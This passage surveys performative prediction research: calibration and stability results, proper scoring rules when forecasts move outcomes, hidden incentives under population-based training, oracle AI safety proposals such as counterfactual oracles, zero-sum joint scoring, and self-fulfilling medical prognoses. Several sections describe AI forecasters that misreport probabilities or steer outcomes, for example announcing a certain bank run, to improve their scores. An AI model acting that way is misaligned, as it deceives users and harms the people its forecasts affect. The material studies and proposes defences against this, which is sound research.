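Mixture dominance is a demanding condition for yes-or-no outcomes. Miller and colleagues note that it holds for any loss if the chance of the outcome is a linear function of the parameters. With squared error, and models that can forecast on both sides of 50%, it holds only in that case. Suppose one lending model leads to a default rate of 10%, another to 20%, and the model halfway between them to 18%, because the effect of higher interest rates levels off. Pooling the first two models' data equally gives a default rate of 15%. A forecast of 10% for everyone has an expected squared error of 0.154 on the halfway model's data but 0.13 on the pooled data. This breaks the condition,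 so the theorem gives the bank no guarantee, however small ε is.

On the other hand, the risk can be convex even when predictions affect the outcome very strongly. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin, where predicting a landslide discourages people from voting. If the prediction shifts the margin by a linear function of θ, and the forecaster uses a linear model, then the forecast error is also linear in θ, so the squared error is convex however large the shift is. The outcome 1 + εθ in the previous section is another example. With ε = 2, retraining moved away from the stable value of −1, yet the risk is (1 + θ)², which is convex and has its minimum at −1. So retraining can diverge even when the optimum is easy to find, though in other problems it can converge to the worst model.

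A deployer who wants the optimum can try slightly different models and move in the direction that lowers the realised loss. If the risk is convex, this works in a reasonable number of steps, but it is typically slow. Miller and colleagues propose a faster method for some problems, in which the deployer first estimates how the model changes the data.

### Why the distance bound doesn't rule this out

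The bound from Perdomo and colleagues in the previous section might seem to rule out such cases, because it places stable and optimal models at most 2Lε/γ apart. For example, if L and γ are 1 and ε is 0.05, the optimal model is within 0.1 of the stable one.

In the fund example, moving z by one unit changes the loss by |θ|, which is at most 1. So L is 1 and the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1 = 1.5. Every position is within 1 of the stable position at 0, so the bound rules out none of them, and the optimum is at the extremes, as far from the stable position as possible.

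A wider range of positions doesn't help, because L grows with it. If positions could go from −10 to 10, L would be 10 and the bound would be 15. In this example, the bound no longer excludes any model once ε reaches 0.5, which is also where the stable model stops being the best one. So the bound and the example don't conflict, and a deployer needs to know both L and ε to rely on the bound.

### A forecaster that passes every test

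Someone might hope to catch bad stable models with stricter checks than a comparison of losses. In his 2025 paper, Perdomo studied a very strict family of calibration tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. If y is the outcome, the forecaster passes the test with tolerance τ when

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ τ.

If c always equals 1, the test checks that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is the kind of correctness considered in the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for applicants under 25 whose forecast is between 20% and 30%, and 0 for everyone else, the test checks calibration within that group. A forecaster is "performatively multicalibrated" with respect to a family of tests if it passes every test in the family on the data its own forecasts produce.

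For yes-or-no outcomes, an equivalent test compares the real outcomes with simulated ones, each generated by tossing a coin whose chance of heads is the forecast. The forecaster passes if no test in the corresponding family can distinguish the two. An observer who sees only this data could easily conclude that the forecaster predicts very well and has no influence on events.

When forecasts influence outcomes but not features, the algorithm from the first section can find such a forecaster no matter how outcomes respond, even if they jump at a threshold. Perdomo's proof uses an older problem called online calibration. In each round, the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule, and then an opponent who knows the rule chooses the next person and outcome. Several known algorithms keep the total error on every test small compared with the number of rounds, even if the opponent is trying to make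 them fail. This guarantee therefore also holds when people merely react to forecasts.

A forecaster can stay calibrated even against an opponent who moves last. The simplest case is a single test, with c always equal to 1. Let S be the sum of all past errors y − p. The algorithm forecasts 100% if S is zero or positive, meaning that past forecasts were not too high on balance, and 0% if S is negative. The new error can't be positive after a forecast of 100% or negative after a forecast of 0%, so it never has the same sign as S. The square of S therefore grows by at most 1 per round. After 10,000 rounds, S is within 100 of zero and the average error is within 0.01 of zero.

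This forecaster is useless because it only predicts 0% or 100%, but it passes the one required test. With a richer set of tests, the algorithm gives more weight to past errors on similar people with similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast at which the weighted sum of those errors is zero.

To turn the game into an ordinary forecaster, Perdomo runs the algorithm on n people, one at a time, and saves the forecasting rule from each round. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random. Its error on each test is at most the algorithm's average error in the game plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. For 100 tests with values between −1 and 1, his bounds guarantee with 95% confidence that every error is below about 0.021 when n is a million. When n is ten thousand, the bound is 0.21, which would be too loose for most purposes.

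Passing the right tests also makes the forecaster stable. If outcomes behave as though they were drawn from its forecasts, no rival can achieve a lower expected squared error on the same data, because the true probabilities minimise that error when the outcomes don't depend on the forecast. The tests need to cover both the forecaster's predictions and its rivals', which limits any rival's advantage to 2τ. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that predict who will connect with whom on a professional network. Its guarantee compares the algorithm with its rivals in hindsight, on the events that the algorithm itself brought about, so it doesn't establish that the algorithm is optimal.

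Perdomo shows how much this difference can matter with the event from the first section whose chance jumps at a forecast of 50%. His forecaster picks with equal probability between 50%, which is a point too low, and a slightly higher number, ½ + α, which is a point too high. The average result of a test c is therefore

0.005 × (c(½) − c(½ + α)).

If c is continuous in the forecast, its two values get closer as α shrinks, and the result goes to zero. The formal theorem covers only continuous bounded tests, although the paper's informal summary includes all bounded tests. A test that treats the two forecasts differently however close they are could still detect a discrepancy, but the discrepancy would be at most 0.01 if the test's values lie between −1 and 1.

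The forecaster's expected squared error is about 0.25, which is essentially the highest possible. It also equals the variance of the event, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. A forecast of 0% would have an error of 0.01 once published, but if the deployer evaluated it on the existing data, where the event happens half the time, its error would appear to be 0.5. Testing calibration on this data would never lead the deployer to try that forecast.

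### Lower loss from more predictable people

It doesn't follow that the deployer should aim for the optimum instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering the performative risk. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's loss on the current data, which a deployer can reduce by learning to predict better. The bracketed term, called steering, is the change in loss from moving the data. When the 0% forecast replaces the 50% forecast in Perdomo's example, the first term is 0.5 and the steering term is −0.49. The new forecast describes the existing population much less accurately, and it scores well only because it changes the population to fit.

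*Performative Power* (2022) describes the same mechanism in firms that optimise the performative risk directly, since they can steer people "towards more predictable behavior". How far a firm can do this depends on its influence. A dominant platform can lower its loss by steering people as well as by predicting better, but for a small lender whose scores barely affect borrowers, the steering term is close to zero, so it can lower its loss only by predicting better.

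In Perdomo's example, squared error can also be the same whether a forecast steers the outcome up or down. Suppose the event is that a student graduates. One student in a hundred graduates if the school forecasts 0%, and 99 in a hundred do if it forecasts 100%. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.01, so both are optimal. Under the calibrated forecaster with the worst possible score, about 50 in a hundred graduate, which is far better for the students than the result of the 0% forecast and far worse than that of the 100% forecast.

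A stable model can be needlessly bad, but a model with a lower loss is better only if the loss measures something the deployer wants. This seems to deserve more weight than either theorem on its own.

### Choosing a loss that names the wanted outcome

Kim and Perdomo (2022) treat the loss as a statement of goals in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. They discuss early warning systems in American schools, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that the school can help those at risk. If the system correctly identifies a struggling student and the help works, the student graduates and the forecast looks wrong, so this success increases the system's squared error.

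The school could instead use the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 for one who doesn't, so that the loss depends only on the outcome. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 100% minimises this loss, and 99% of students graduate under it. But the loss doesn't measure accuracy. If the school helps every student with a low forecast, minimising the loss can mean giving everyone a low forecast, including students who would have graduated anyway. Kim and Perdomo allow the loss to depend on the student and the decision as well as the outcome, so a school could also include the cost of the help.

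People disagree about the right loss or change their minds, and under the usual approach each new loss requires new training. Kim and Perdomo propose a "performative omnipredictor" to avoid this retraining. This single model estimates the chance of the outcome for each combination of person and decision. Given any loss from a chosen collection, a user can compute the expected loss of each decision and choose the decision with the lowest. The resulting decisions must do about as well as the best rule in a benchmark set, with each rule judged on the outcomes it would cause.

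For example, suppose there are two types of student and two types of support. A student has an 80% chance of graduating with the matching support and a 20% chance with the other. A school that wants students to graduate should always give them the matching support, and someone with the opposite goal should always give them the other.

Now suppose the school assigns support at random and fits a logistic regression to the student's type and the type of support. Students of each type graduate half the time, as do students on each type of support, so the regression predicts 50% for everyone. Its forecasts are calibrated for each type of student and each type of support, but they don't help the school choose between the two supports. Adding a term for the combination of student and support would fix this example, but in general the modeller doesn't know which terms are missing.

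Kim and Perdomo solve this by testing the model's estimates of what each decision rule would lead to. For every loss function in the collection, the predicted loss must be close to the loss that would really occur, both for each rule in the benchmark set and for the decisions the model recommends. The recommended decisions then do nearly as well as any benchmark rule. Their real loss is close to their predicted loss, which is no higher than that of any benchmark rule because the recommendations minimise predicted loss, and each benchmark rule's predicted loss is close to its real loss.

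These tests cover the consequences of decisions that the deployer hasn't adopted, so they lead to optimality, while Perdomo's calibration tests lead only to stability. Kim and Perdomo prove that a suitable model always exists for bounded losses, and that its size depends on the complexity of the losses and benchmark rules, not that of the world. The model can therefore be useful without fully describing how people respond.

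The results apply to yes-or-no outcomes and a limited set of possible decisions. They also assume that decisions don't change people's features, which excludes cases where applicants game a credit score. The learning algorithm needs data from decisions assigned at random, so a school would have to give some students support that it suspects is wrong for them. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn such a model from ordinary records, where the people who received each decision may differ in ways that the records don't show. An omnipredictor also serves opposing goals equally well. In the student example, one user could use the model to raise the graduation rate to 80%, and another could use the same model to lower it to 20%.

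## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy who can influence the outcome

Retraining ignores a model's influence on its data, but a forecaster who understands that influence can use it. If rewarded for accuracy, the forecaster may score higher by announcing a wrong probability, as the optimal model for the biased coin did. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether a different reward would remove this incentive. They call a forecast honest if it equals the probability the forecaster expects once the forecast is public, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

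### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the announced probabilities and the outcome. It is proper if honest reporting gives the highest expected score whenever the forecast can't affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in training large language models. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. With two outcomes, this equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so maximising it also minimises the squared error used in earlier sections.

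Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who announces 70% has an expected quadratic score of 0.58, and one who announces 60% or 80% has 0.56. An honest forecast has a higher expected score when the event is easier to predict, rising from 0.5 at 50% to 0.82 at 90% and 1 at 100%. This is harmless for rain, because the forecaster can't make the weather more predictable, but it matters when the forecast changes the odds.

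### A bank run that the forecaster can cause

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, much as the depositors in Merton's parable acted on a rumour. If the system announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

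The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The expected quadratic scores follow from the function:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance once announced | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain. Compared with an honest forecast of 90%, this makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by 0.078, while overstating the probability by 5.4 percentage points reduces it by only 0.006. The announcement also makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% tie because the score doesn't measure whether the bank survives.

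Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who announced certainty would risk an infinite penalty. The best report is instead about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%.

Now suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, observes how often runs follow its forecast, and announces that frequency next time. Starting from 50%, its forecasts fall to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually settle at 10%. Starting from 70%, they rise to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and settle at 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.2 per round. The procedure ends in an honest forecast in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the banks will probably survive.

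### Why the best report is almost never honest

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For a strictly proper rule, G is a strictly convex curve. The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery showed that G determines the whole rule. To find the expected score of someone who announces p when the truth is q, draw the tangent to the curve at p and read off its height at q:

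S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch. A forecaster who can't change q therefore does best by announcing p = q.

If the announcement changes the truth, then q = f(p). At the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, the slope of the expected score must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the forecaster's misstatement. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, so that f′(p) = 0, or if G is flat at that point. A strictly convex G is flat at no more than one point, which is 50% for the quadratic and logarithmic scores. A fixed point would therefore meet one of these conditions only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise by showing that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability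 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

The same equation limits how large the misstatement can be. For any number of outcomes, the distance between the announced and true probabilities is at most

L_f × L_G / γ.

L_f is the most the true probabilities can change per unit of change in the forecast, so it corresponds to the sensitivity ε in retraining. L_G is the steepest slope of G, which measures how much a forecaster can gain when the outcome becomes more predictable. γ is the smallest curvature of G, and a larger γ increases the penalty for misreporting.

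For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the misstatement is at most L_f times the distance between the report and 50%. In the biased coin example, L_f was 0.2 and the optimal report of 83.3% was 33.3 percentage points above 50%, so the limit is 6.7 points. The misstatement reaches this limit, since the true probability was 76.7%. Across all reports, the error is at most 0.5 × L_f under the quadratic score and about 0.22 × L_f under the logarithmic score.

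### Changing the rule

With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G that curves sharply relative to its slope. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L_f/K.

The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. Suppose L_f is 0.5 and the designer tolerates an error of one percentage point, which requires K = 50. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this score might learn almost nothing about events near 50%, and a human forecaster would need to earn cents for some questions and fortunes for others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

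A rule of this kind also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. Since e^(Kp) rises with p, the newspaper's system would announce close to 90%. If the designer swapped the labels of the two outcomes, the system would announce close to 10%. The designer can therefore choose which end the forecaster favours, but has to know in advance which end is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even if the designer knows L_f. When influence is weak, the best achievable guarantee still allows an error proportional to L_f. One can picture why with three outcomes, where the possible forecasts fill a triangle and the graph of G is a surface above it. For the error to be tiny, the surface must curve sharply in every direction relative to its slope, so its contour lines must bend tightly. But contour lines that cross the whole triangle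 can't bend tightly everywhere.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes. They found the report with the best quadratic score for 948 of them; the other calculations took too long. The distance between the announced and true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. Errors above 5 to 10% were therefore common, but the reactions were randomly generated, so the simulation doesn't measure how much influence real forecasters have.

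### Which training procedures reward steering

Whether a trained forecaster learns to steer the outcome depends on which outcomes training uses to judge an alternative forecast. Retraining and ordinary gradient steps use the outcomes the current forecast produced, so if they converge, they converge to fixed points.

The newspaper's system could instead try many announcements and record the reward for each. Those rewards would reflect each announcement's effect on the outcome, so the system would learn to announce that a run is certain. Reinforcement-learning methods that estimate the reward of each possible forecast work this way.

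No-regret learning can lead to either result, depending on which outcomes are used to score the rival forecasters. An algorithm has no regret if its average shortfall against the best rival shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rivals on the outcomes that the algorithm's announcements cause. The best rival then always announces f(p), and under mild conditions the regret vanishes exactly when the algorithm's average forecasting error does. If each rival were instead scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have caused, an algorithm without regret would have to find the best-scoring forecast, whether or not it was honest.

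In their model of a prediction market, every trader submits one forecast, and the public sees the average, weighted by capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has a hundredth of a lone forecaster's influence, so the limit on that trader's error is a hundredth as large. The market price ends up close to a fixed point if all traders are small, but it can be badly wrong if one trader holds most of the capital.

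### Incentives that a second layer of training reveals

Besides training models with gradient steps, developers may compare them and keep the ones that perform best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the effects of this selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it, perhaps because its training never connects its recommendations to the later readership.

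They used population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth. They then built two small tests in which a model could gain by changing the inputs.

In the prediction test, a model predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. The model can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier. In the other test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns one point more in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect.

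Ordinary learners passed both tests, but they often failed under population-based training with large populations, even though the researchers hadn't changed the loss or the rewards. The selection step compared models after their earlier behaviour had affected their inputs, so it tended to copy models that had made their later inputs easier to handle. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

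The failures occurred even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon doesn't fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, and so is probably collecting the benefit. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without a second layer. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It learned the value of each action mostly while repeating that action, so it credited cooperation with the benefits of earlier cooperation.

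Context swapping, the attempted remedy, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so each investment benefits a learner other than the one that made it. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection every round.

It didn't work well in their simulation of a news site, where showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers return more often the more they like what they see. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, it caused more change for the same accuracy. The researchers built the simulated readers to be changeable, so the result is about the effect of the training method, not how easily real readers change.

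### Would a pure predictor look for convenient fixed points?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, as a safer alternative to systems that act in the world. The proposal is much less appealing if a powerful oracle would choose its answers to make the world more predictable.

One argument is that a capable predictor will learn that people read its answers, so it can be accurate only by finding an answer that stays true after they read it. There may be several such answers, and some will lead to outcomes that are easier to predict. Since training favours models with low loss, it should favour models that choose those answers.

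The main objection is that gradient training doesn't compare fixed points. Suppose the highest fixed point in the bank example were 80% instead of 90%. An honest forecast of 80% would score 0.68 and an honest forecast of 10% would score 0.82, but a forecaster who started at 70% and retrained would still settle at 80%.

This is a good answer about what the updates reward, but it doesn't settle what the trained model will do. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on the scoring-rule paper, consider an oracle trained on historical data. The oracle's answers didn't affect any of the outcomes in that data, so a model that takes its influence into account and one that ignores it can fit the data equally well and differ only once people start to act on their answers.

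Some researchers call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it is predicting. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are somewhat more hopeful about myopia, in which an oracle considers only the accuracy of its current answer and not the effect on later questions. Myopia could plausibly arise by default, but it wouldn't stop an oracle from steering the outcome of the current question.

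The dispute is therefore about how a model generalises and what else selects it. The proof that honest reports are almost never optimal doesn't settle either question, because it assumes a forecaster that already maximises its expected score. The tests by Krueger and colleagues support the worry about outside selection, but they used very small models and don't show whether a large predictor trained only by gradient descent would start searching for convenient answers. A predictor that doesn't search isn't necessarily safe either, since the newspaper's forecasts could drift to 90% without anyone or anything preferring a run.

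### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to stop an oracle's answer from affecting its score through the outcome. As Rubi and Johannes describe the training, a random device hides a small share of the oracle's answers until the questions have resolved, and only these answers count towards training. Since nobody read them before then, they couldn't have influenced the outcome, and an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal again. The oracle learns to answer every question as though its answer would stay hidden, which is why it is called a counterfactual oracle.

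The counterfactual oracle's forecast is what Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction, and publishing it can make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle answers 15%, but if the newspaper publishes this, the chance falls to 12.5%. The published answer is then slightly wrong, and the error could be much larger for something like a share price. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run, but its users must work out for themselves how the public will react.

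Training is also slow and leaves some questions unanswered. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only 1% of its questions, and users get no answer to those. People who want the answer are likely to rephrase the question and ask again. If the oracle answers the second version openly, its view gets out, and the outcome used to score the hidden answer is no longer free of the oracle's influence.

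Using several oracles can undo the protection. Suppose two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody would see its own answer but people would see the other's. If the two answers are similar, hiding one changes little, and the pair can settle on a fixed point just as a single ordinary oracle could. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require forecasts about a world in which no oracles can exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to make such forecasts, because no real question resolves in that world.

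### Setting forecasters against one another

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers forecasts that guide decisions. In his example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. As in the earlier example of an outcome that jumps at a threshold, no forecast is correct and retraining never settles on one. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care and has an expected squared error of 0.13.

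The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts instead, one for the risk with extra care and one for the risk without it. If the forecasts affect patients only through the choice of treatment, neither can change its own outcome. But the forecaster can influence which one the hospital tests. An honest forecast of 90% without extra care has an expected squared error of 0.09, while an honest forecast of 20% with it has an expected squared error of 0.16. The forecaster therefore scores better by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, because the hospital then withholds the care and never tests that claim.

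In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can avoid this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule that rewarded survival directly could avoid it, but the decision-maker would have to specify how much each outcome is worth. Another known solution is to give every option, including terrible ones, some chance of being chosen.

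Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, everyone's score rises equally and the gain cancels out. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care and correctly forecast that 90% would die without it. The hospital withholds the care, and each forecaster's reward is zero. If one of them instead gives the true figure of 20% for patients with extra care, the hospital provides it. The expected squared error is then 0.16 for the honest forecaster and about 0.72 for the other, so the honest forecaster's reward is the difference, about 0.56. A forecaster who exaggerates the benefits of an action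 also does worse, because the hospital would act on the forecast and a more accurate rival would win.

Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs. He also proves that the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment works.

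The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. They establish a strict incentive for honesty only about the option the decision-maker takes, although the decision-maker could extend it to other acceptable options by occasionally choosing them. The result also depends on each forecaster treating the others' reports as fixed. Two copies of one model that always gave the same answer would have no incentive to be honest, because they would earn zero whether or not they lied. The method also does not address the reactions of the newspaper's readers, who respond to a forecast directly, unless someone can turn those reactions into a set of options to forecast separately.

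Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the options with the highest predicted value. To make steering easy to learn, he trained the forecasting models with gradients that included their forecasts' effect on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about the options the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all options and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

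In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer, and compared zero-sum scoring with removing the part of the gradient that ran through the decision. When a model competed against an identical copy, the two methods worked about equally well because their gradients were almost the same. When he randomly disabled parts of the network so that the two forecasts differed slightly, zero-sum scoring removed the steering faster and more completely. He suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision-maker takes the option the two forecasters disagree about. These forecasters were versions of a single model with nearly the same information, so the experiments don't test how zero-sum scoring would work with forecasters who know substantially different things.

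## Medical predictions that bring about the outcomes that confirm them

The forecasters in the previous section changed outcomes because people read their forecasts or because steering the outcomes could improve their scores. Medical predictions mostly change outcomes through treatment decisions, and they can do harm even when no one has an incentive to mislead. For example, a doctor may predict that a patient will do badly and withhold a treatment that seems futile, and the patient then does badly. If the treatment would have helped, the prediction caused harm, but it looks correct in the hospital's records.

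Some prognostic tools are meant for this kind of decision. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a prediction model can harm patients in this way and still pass the usual checks.

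### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In their example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of its side effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those most likely to survive six months, and its researchers fit a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Everyone in the centre's past records had radiotherapy, and patients with fast-growing tumours still died sooner. The model therefore predicts a lower chance of survival for them, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

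Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no figures for this example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without it, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do.

| Policy | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
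|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The last column measures discrimination, a model's ability to give higher forecasts to patients who go on to have the outcome. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

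Twenty more patients die under the new policy, and the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The average squared error also improves, falling from 0.24 to 0.22, although the model's 40% forecast for fast-growing tumours is now twice the true survival rate. As in the biased coin example, the gain in predictability outweighs the error in the forecast.

### When harm doesn't lower the AUC

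The formal version has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one feature x with two possible values. Let s₁(x) and s₀(x) be the chances of survival with and without treatment for patients with feature value x. A policy π(x) is 1 if doctors treat these patients and 0 if they don't. The old policy, π₀, ignores the feature and treats either everyone or no one. The new policy, π_f, treats patients whose forecast is above a threshold, so it treats one group and not the other. The mix of patients is the same under both policies.

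Deploying the model then changes a group's survival by

[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [s₁(x) − s₀(x)].

The model harms the group if this product is negative, which happens when doctors stop a treatment that helps or start one that hurts.

Since the old policy treated both groups alike, the new one changes treatment for only one of them. The AUC rises if this change improves survival in the group with the higher survival forecast or worsens it in the other group. If the treatment helps both groups, the AUC therefore rises only when the high-forecast group gains the treatment or the low-forecast group loses it. In the second case, the model harms the low-forecast group even though its AUC rises.

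Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after deployment, which is closer to what earlier sections called self-confirming. These conditions don't require any particular accuracy on past data. A high AUC before deployment, even on patients from other hospitals, therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy will help.

A change in the AUC can still be informative to someone who knows what doctors did before the model arrived:

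| Outcome predicted | Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Those likely to survive | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Those likely to survive | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

To test whether this kind of harm requires extreme treatment effects, the researchers calculated outcomes for a grid of moderate effects, which multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. Even when the treatment was beneficial on average, some combinations harmed patients while the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The same happened with treatments that helped one group and hurt the other. Because the researchers chose the grid themselves, the results can't be used to estimate how many models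 in real hospitals are harmful.

The table above is also hard to apply because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one before a hospital adopts a model, and they may overrule the model afterwards. If treatment changes in both groups, the AUC can rise while one group benefits and the other is harmed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work and recommend the table only for judging a model after a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

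### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The paper's second theorem shows more generally that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

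Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this in an appendix to their 2023 preprint. Because the forecasts are calibrated on both the old and the new data, each group's forecast equals its survival under both the old and the new policy. Survival therefore can't have changed, so the product in the formula above is zero, and one of its two factors must be zero.

This argument works only if each forecast is given to a single kind of patient. That is true when the model uses one two-valued feature and gives a different forecast for each value. But a realistic model gives the same forecast to many kinds of patients, and calibration constrains only their average outcome. Suppose patients of types A and B are equally common, all get a 40% forecast of survival, and 40% of each type survive with treatment. Without treatment, 30% of type A and 50% of type B survive. If doctors stop treating both types, the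 model stays perfectly calibrated, but type A patients die more often and type B patients less often.

A weaker result holds for any number of features. A calibrated model's average forecast equals the average outcome. If the patients are the same before and after deployment, the forecasts are too. A model that is calibrated both times therefore can't have changed average survival, though it may have changed who survives.

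"Not useful" is also too strong if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome. Suppose the cancer centre had instead stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, where it does not affect survival. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and half the patients would have avoided the side effects. This would have achieved the centre's original aim of reducing overtreatment.

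In practice, calibration is never exact either. Among 1,000 patients with a forecast of 40%, the observed survival rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A two-point drop, or 20 additional deaths, could easily be mistaken for noise. An unrelated improvement in care could also cancel the harm and keep the model calibrated.

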